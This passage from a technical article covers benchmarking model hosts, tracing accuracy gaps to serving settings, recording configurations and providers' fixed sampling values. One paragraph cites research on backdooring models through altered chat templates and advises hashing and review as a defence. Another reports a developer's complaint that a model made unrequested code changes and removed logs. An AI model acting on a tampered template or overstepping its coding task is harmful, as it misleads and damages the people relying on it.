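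AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and Parasail's median was just one question below the leaders'. The average over all runs is a finer measure. Thirty questions and 32 runs give 960 answers, and if these were independent, the standard error near 93 per cent would be

√(0.933 × 0.067 / 960) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

But answers to the same question are not independent. A model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again, so later runs add less information than new questions would. If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 31ρ:

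| Correlation ρ | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 points |
| 0.2 | 2.2 points |
| 0.5 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 4.6 points |

In the last row, the model always solves 28 questions and always fails the other two, so the 960 answers provide no more information than 30 would, one per question.

These larger errors apply to a host's accuracy on competition maths in general. When two hosts answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, so part of the uncertainty cancels in the difference between them. The tester should therefore calculate the difference in success rate for each question and divide the standard deviation of those 30 differences by √30.

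Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced such single comparisons with an Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026. The index gives equal weight to tool calls, hard reasoning questions and recall from long documents, and expresses each host's score as a percentage of the score from the company's own server with the official weights. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* bases the confidence intervals on the variation between repeated runs. The intervals therefore show whether a host differs from the reference on these questions. They would probably be wider if they also allowed for the choice of questions, of which the long-document test has only 25.

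In autumn 2026, 15 hosts scored between 78 and 104 per cent of the reference on Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Ten scored 97 per cent or more. The others were Novita (93), Cerebras (92), Groq (90), Together AI (81) and Google Vertex (78). Amazon, near the bottom in 2025, now had the highest score, while Together AI had dropped from the top group to second from last. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons test different skills, so these changes in rank don't prove that either service changed.

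Hosting services change over time. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, looked for the cheapest reliable host for each of several open models and repeated their tests after 13 and 43 days. The best choice changed in 4 of 17 cases over the first period and in 2 of 18 over the second, mostly for reasons other than price.

### Settings, weights or software

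A low benchmark score doesn't show what caused it. Artificial Analysis found that hosts of gpt-oss-120b differed in how they handled tool calls, with some scoring 22 per cent on the tool-call test, compared with 37 for the reference. Some endpoints also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested effort. For GLM-5.2, strict output limits cut some hosts' scores on hard questions to half the reference score or less. The lowest-scoring endpoints for both models wrote about half as many tokens as the reference, so low token use is a quick clue that an output limit or the reasoning effort is the cause.

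Mild compression is less likely to explain a large gap. When Cai and colleagues reduced five models to an 8-bit format, the models' MMLU scores changed by less than half a point. The damage can be greater on harder tests. For example, Llama 3 8B's score on a set of competition maths problems fell from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent. The advertised precision isn't a reliable guide to accuracy either, since He and colleagues found endpoints with the same precision label and very different accuracy. One host's Llama 3.3 70B was close to normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. OpenAI itself published most of gpt-oss's weights in a 4-bit format, so "4-bit" on a host's page doesn't mean that the host compressed them.

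The serving program can change a model's output even when the weights and settings are the same. Mei and colleagues cite as evidence *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which isolates this effect by running the same models on five serving programs. Many comparisons vary more than the software. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, reports gaps of 10 points or more in security tests of gpt-oss-20b between Transformers on one type of GPU and vLLM on another, so the hardware or the software could be responsible.

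A tester with a reference server can narrow down the cause of a gap between it and the host by matching the host's setup in stages. The tester first gives the reference server the host's limits, reasoning effort and sampling settings. If the gap closes, those settings explain it. If it doesn't, the tester can load weights compressed in the same way as the host's, where these are available. Any gap that remains probably comes from the host's software or hardware.

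### From symptom to setting

The symptom often suggests where to start.

| Symptom | First setting to check | If that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers run on | The server's list of end tokens | A minimum length, or an option that ignores the end token |
| The model invents user turns | Whether that list includes the end-of-turn token | Whether the template opens the assistant's turn |
| Markers appear in the text | The option that hides special tokens, and whether the tokenizer files declare these tokens special | The parser for reasoning and tool calls |
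| Tool calls are missing | The generation prompt at the end of the formatted text, which vLLM left out for Kimi K2 | The tool-call parser |
| Text is cut off | The length limit if the finish reason is `length`, or the stop sequences if it is `stop` | The context length, and the tokens spent on reasoning |
| The reply loops | A temperature of 0 | Heavy quantization of the weights |
| Foreign characters appear | The temperature and filters in force | The server's own token-picking code, as in Anthropic's 2025 incident |
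| Code completion skips a character | Whether the prompt ends inside a token, and whether token healing is on | The layout of the fill-in-the-middle prompt |

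## Recording, fixing and changing the settings

A test result applies to one combination of weights and settings. If w stands for the weights and s for everything around them, a test measures score(w, s). A team that then deploys the same weights with settings s′ is assuming that

score(w, s′) ≈ score(w, s)

### When new settings need new tests

The best reason to treat new settings like new weights is that some settings change behaviour just as much. A missing generation prompt reduced Kimi K2's valid tool calls on vLLM by five-sixths. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on an exam by 38 points, and dropping one end token from a list made Phi-4 write unrelated text after short answers. Few teams would release new weights without testing them, but an edit to a configuration file can reach every user within minutes.

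Providers also change settings to alter behaviour on purpose. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p in its programming interface from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, to improve answers and reduce tool errors. The new value removes at most about 1 per cent of the probability at each step, so it affects up to about ten tokens, on average, in a reply of 1,000. Customers who relied on the default got slightly different behaviour from the same models unless they set top-p to 0.999.

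Many settings changes have almost no effect. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, moving the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the share of complete answers by less than half a percentage point. Testing also takes a lot of compute. The full Kimi Vendor Verifier took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, or 240 GPU-hours, so a team that repeated it for a weekly change would use about 12,500 GPU-hours a year. No one can test every combination in advance, because ten settings with three plausible values each give 59,049 combinations.

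The size of an edit says little about its effect, so it makes more sense to sort changes by what they can affect:

| What changes | Examples | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly nothing | Tokenizer files saved again, a tidied template | Compare the token IDs for a fixed set of conversations, and stop there if they all match |
| A value within a range already tested on this model | Temperature from 0.6 to 0.7, a higher length limit | A short comparison on the application's own questions |
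| The software or the arithmetic | A new server version, different GPUs, speculative decoding, mild quantization | The same comparison, plus tool calls and borderline refusals |
| The prompt, the end of the reply or the amount of reasoning | A new template, end token, stop sequence or effort level | The full set of tests, including conversations with several turns |
| A value outside the tested range | Temperature above 1, a repetition penalty | The full set of tests |

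Each model needs its own tested range of settings. La Rosa's temperature sweep barely affected the output of some models and ruined that of others, including two built on the same base model.

Small changes can also add up. Ten changes that each lower a score by half a point would lower it by five points together, but comparing each version only with the previous one might not reveal any of these drops. Each new version therefore also needs to be compared with the last fully tested version.

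### What to record

A team can compare two versions only if it knows what was in each. For files, teams usually store a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different hash.

Here is a record for an invented helpdesk application that runs Qwen3-8B on its own server. The hashes are also invented and are shortened to four characters.

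| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Version | helpdesk-14, which replaced helpdesk-13 on 1 December 2026 |
| Weights | Qwen3-8B in BF16, hash 4be1 |
| Tokenizer files | `tokenizer.json` a90c, `tokenizer_config.json` 71d2 |
| Other model files | `config.json` 5d07, `generation_config.json` e3b8 |
| Chat template | Hash 0f3e, generation prompt on, reasoning on |
| System prompt | Hash 88b4 |
| Token IDs of 12 test conversations | Hash c58a |
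| Sampling | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, min-p 0, no penalties, no fixed seed |
| End tokens | 151645 and 151643 |
| Stop sequences | None |
| Limits | 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together, context length 40,960 |
| Server | vLLM 0.18.0, with the full launch command |
| Hardware and speed options | GPU type, batch-invariant mode off, speculative decoding off |
| Tests | Full set on 24 November, comparison with helpdesk-13 on 30 November |

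The sampling row should hold the values in force on the server, not just those in the request.

The hash of the test conversations detects changes that the file hashes miss. An update to the software that reads a tokenizer file can change the token IDs even if the file stays the same. Encoding the same 12 conversations after every update and comparing the hashes reveals this in seconds.

Hashes also help to detect tampering. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an altered template can change a model's behaviour without any change to the weights, and that downloaded templates mostly come with no guarantee of their origin. A hash taken after the download shows only that the file hasn't changed since, so the team should also compare the template with the copy on the model maker's page and review any differences. They should set the server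 not to start if the hash doesn't match the record.

### When the name stays the same

Customers of a hosted model can't hash its files, so the record needs the exact model name, the host, the date, every value sent and any value the service reports back.

Providers intentionally change which model some names refer to. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company updated the model behind `chat-latest` on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a test from September describes a model that the name no longer refers to. Anthropic states that `claude-opus-5` is a fixed model ID, even though it contains no date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says that dated snapshots keep behaviour consistent, but it lists only the undated name `gpt-6-astra`.

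The software around a model can change while the model's name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug in how its service encoded images for them. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images, so OpenAI recommended that customers who send images run their evaluations again.

A service that passes requests on to another company can also change the settings. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of its two fields for reasoning effort when it sent a request to a Claude model. Since then, according to OpenRouter (2026), the field has taken effect on Claude 4.6 and newer models. An application that had sent "low" in that field for months could start getting less thorough answers that day, even though its code and model had not changed. Repeating a small set of test questions every day or week is the only practical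 way for a customer to notice such a change.

### How often code leaves settings open

Many projects couldn't fill in a record like the one above from their own code. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, searched 692 open-source projects that use language models for nine kinds of poor practice. Their program, SpecDetect4LLM, scanned 171,194 Python files and found at least one problem in 73.5 per cent of the projects. These are the results for the settings:

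| Problem in the code | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Model name without a fixed version | 55.1% |
| Temperature not set | 43.9% |
| No limits on tokens, waiting time or retries | 42.1% |
| Temperature set together with top-p or top-k | 13.4% |
| Reasoning effort not set for a reasoning model | 0.9% |

The program reads one file at a time, so it raises a false alarm if a project sets its temperature in a shared file. People checked a sample of 381 files by hand and confirmed 33 of the program's 42 temperature alerts, but found 15 cases it had missed. For limits, they confirmed 18 of 23 alerts and found 14 missed cases. Since the program missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, the percentages are probably not inflated by much.

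If a team leaves the temperature unset, the default may suit the task, but it can change when the team moves to another host or model. The project's history will then contain no record of why the answers changed. The Japanese evaluation tool with the unstable grader had this fault.

The advice against combining temperature with top-p is more doubtful. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues argue that using both makes it hard to tell which setting is responsible for the result. But the makers of Qwen3 and Kimi recommend using both. With such models, it is better to set both and record which program applies them, since the order varies between programs.

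For the other problems, the study recommends sending all calls to the model through one shared piece of code that sets the limits and rejects model names without a fixed version. Anyone who needs to know what the settings were then has only one place to look.

### A procedure for changing a setting

1. Write the new record next to the old one and check that they differ only where intended. If two settings have to change, test them one at a time where possible.
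2. Decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, and in which measures.
3. Compare the token IDs and the formatted prompts for the fixed conversations. An unexpected difference here should stop the change before anyone pays for a longer test.
4. Run the old and new settings on the same questions, along with whatever else the kind of change calls for. Run the old settings twice, to see how many answers change anyway.
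5. Send a small share of real requests to the new version. Keep each conversation on one version throughout.
6. Watch the finish reasons, reply lengths, invalid tool calls, refusals and loops in both groups. Complaints from users matter too, since they pointed to several of the faults in earlier sections before any test did.
7. Keep the old files and the old server software ready, and practise the switch back before it is needed.

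The fourth step works best as a paired test, which looks only at the questions where the two versions differ. Suppose there are 400 questions. The old settings alone get b = 30 of them right, the new settings alone get c = 14 right, and on the other 356 both succeed or both fail. The change in accuracy is

(c − b) / n = (14 − 30) / 400 = −4 percentage points

and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n ≈ 1.6 points

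If the new settings made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time, so the loss is probably real. If the team had instead tested each version on a separate set of 400 questions, with accuracy near 80 per cent, the standard error of the difference would have been 2.8 points, and the same loss could easily have been due to chance.

A test can find no difference even when there is one. With a standard error of 1.6 points, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a true loss of about three points. A team that can't accept a loss that large needs more questions in its test.

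The trial on real requests is meant to catch rare faults. If a fault spoils one reply in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A service with 100,000 requests a day that sends 1 per cent of them to the new version would collect that many in three days. Some faults also appear only under particular conditions. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a trial made up of short, fresh conversations would have missed it.

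Switching back to an earlier model can remove reasoning from open conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 ties its stored reasoning to the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, if an application switches from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 during a conversation, the service removes the earlier reasoning and the request still succeeds. MiniMax's tests showed that models can lose accuracy without their earlier reasoning, so it may be safer to let open conversations finish on the new version and send only new conversations to the old one.

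### Providers take over the sampling settings

Customers of the largest companies now have fewer sampling settings to record, because those companies have started to fix them.

Anthropic restricted sampling settings in two steps. When it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it told developers to set either temperature or top-p, not both. Its guide for developers moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 listed this rule as a breaking change and warned that requests containing both would fail. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, any value of temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default returns an error. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

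OpenAI restricted its reasoning models in a similar way. A table compiled by users in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p only when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, has no "none" level and doesn't support custom temperature or top-p. It also doesn't return log probabilities, so users can't run the most sensitive software test for comparing a deployment with a reference.

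Google first advised against changing the temperature on Gemini 3, then stopped letting users change it on later models. Tech Dev Notes (2026) dates the change in Google's documentation to 21 July 2026. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and it says future generations will return an error if a request sets them. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* adds that setting frequency or presence penalties already causes an error. Moonshot AI also fixes the sampling values for Kimi K2.5, according to its *models overview*.

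As a result, the same request can have different outcomes depending on where it goes:

| Request with a temperature of 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic | Error |
| Claude Opus 4.7, through OpenRouter | Succeeds, but the value has no effect |
| GPT-6 Astra | Custom value not supported |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Succeeds, but the value has no effect |

OpenRouter treats Claude Sonnet 5 in the same way as Opus 4.7.

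A product can stop working if a service returns an error for a setting it no longer accepts. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the makers of the code editor Cursor confirmed that it failed with Opus 4.7 on Amazon's hosting service because it was still sending a temperature. If the service ignores the value instead, the product keeps running, but its records show a temperature that wasn't used. Services could avoid both problems by accepting the request and reporting the values they used.

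### Fixed settings or developers' control

One argument for fixed settings is that reasoning models work badly at low temperatures. Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026) summarises Google's advice to leave Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0 because lower values can cause loops and worse mathematics. Experiments on open reasoning models support this advice, since greedy decoding made several of them loop. But those models were small or heavily compressed, and the experiments are weak evidence of how a large commercial model behaves at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.5.

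Fixed settings also bring the provider's tests closer to what customers receive. If every customer uses the same sampling settings, the provider can measure accuracy and refusals under those settings. If customers could change them, one might raise the temperature to 1.5, which the provider may never have tested.

Developers have answered that they need control over these settings. *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, an unsigned post on Google's developer forum, lists uses that depend on it. Customer service and data extraction need consistent answers, while advertising copy and game dialogue need variety. Researchers need to state their settings so others can repeat their studies, and safety researchers need to test a model at several temperatures. The post also asks for three to six months' notice before a company removes a setting.

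Contrary to the post, a temperature of 0 doesn't make code generation reproducible on an ordinary server, because rounding and batch sizes can change the output. The post's comparison of competitors is also wrong about Anthropic, since it says Claude Opus 4.8 offers full control. The argument about variety is stronger. An application that makes many attempts at a hard problem and keeps the one that passes a check can gain from a higher temperature, and a prompt that asks for variety isn't known to have the same effect. The point about safety research is also sound. If customers can't change the temperature, they don't need to know how the model behaves at other values, but testers lose a way to find out how close the model came to complying when it refused.

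Users also dispute that the default is best for every task. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a developer complained that at a temperature of 1.0 the model made unrequested changes to code, removed logs and created bugs. This is one person's experience, but outsiders have little evidence to counter it. Economist Writing Every Day notes that commercial labs don't publish full details of how they chose their defaults, and that 1 is simply the temperature that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Providers could partly answer this objection by publishing the fixed values and the tests behind them, and by announcing any changes.

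### Effort as the new setting

What customers can still adjust is mainly how much the model reasons. Anthropic calls this setting effort and Google calls it the thinking level. It needs the same care as temperature did, because its defaults change too. The table shows what happens to a request that sets neither thinking nor effort when a developer changes only the model's name:

| Model | What the request gets |
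|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No thinking |
| Claude Opus 5 | Thinking on, at high effort |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Thinking on, at medium effort |

The same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. It advises developers to set the effort explicitly and to retest the levels on their own tasks.

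Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 can cut answers short, because thinking now uses part of the length limit. Anthropic tells developers to revisit the limit for any task that used to run without thinking, and suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for the two highest effort levels.
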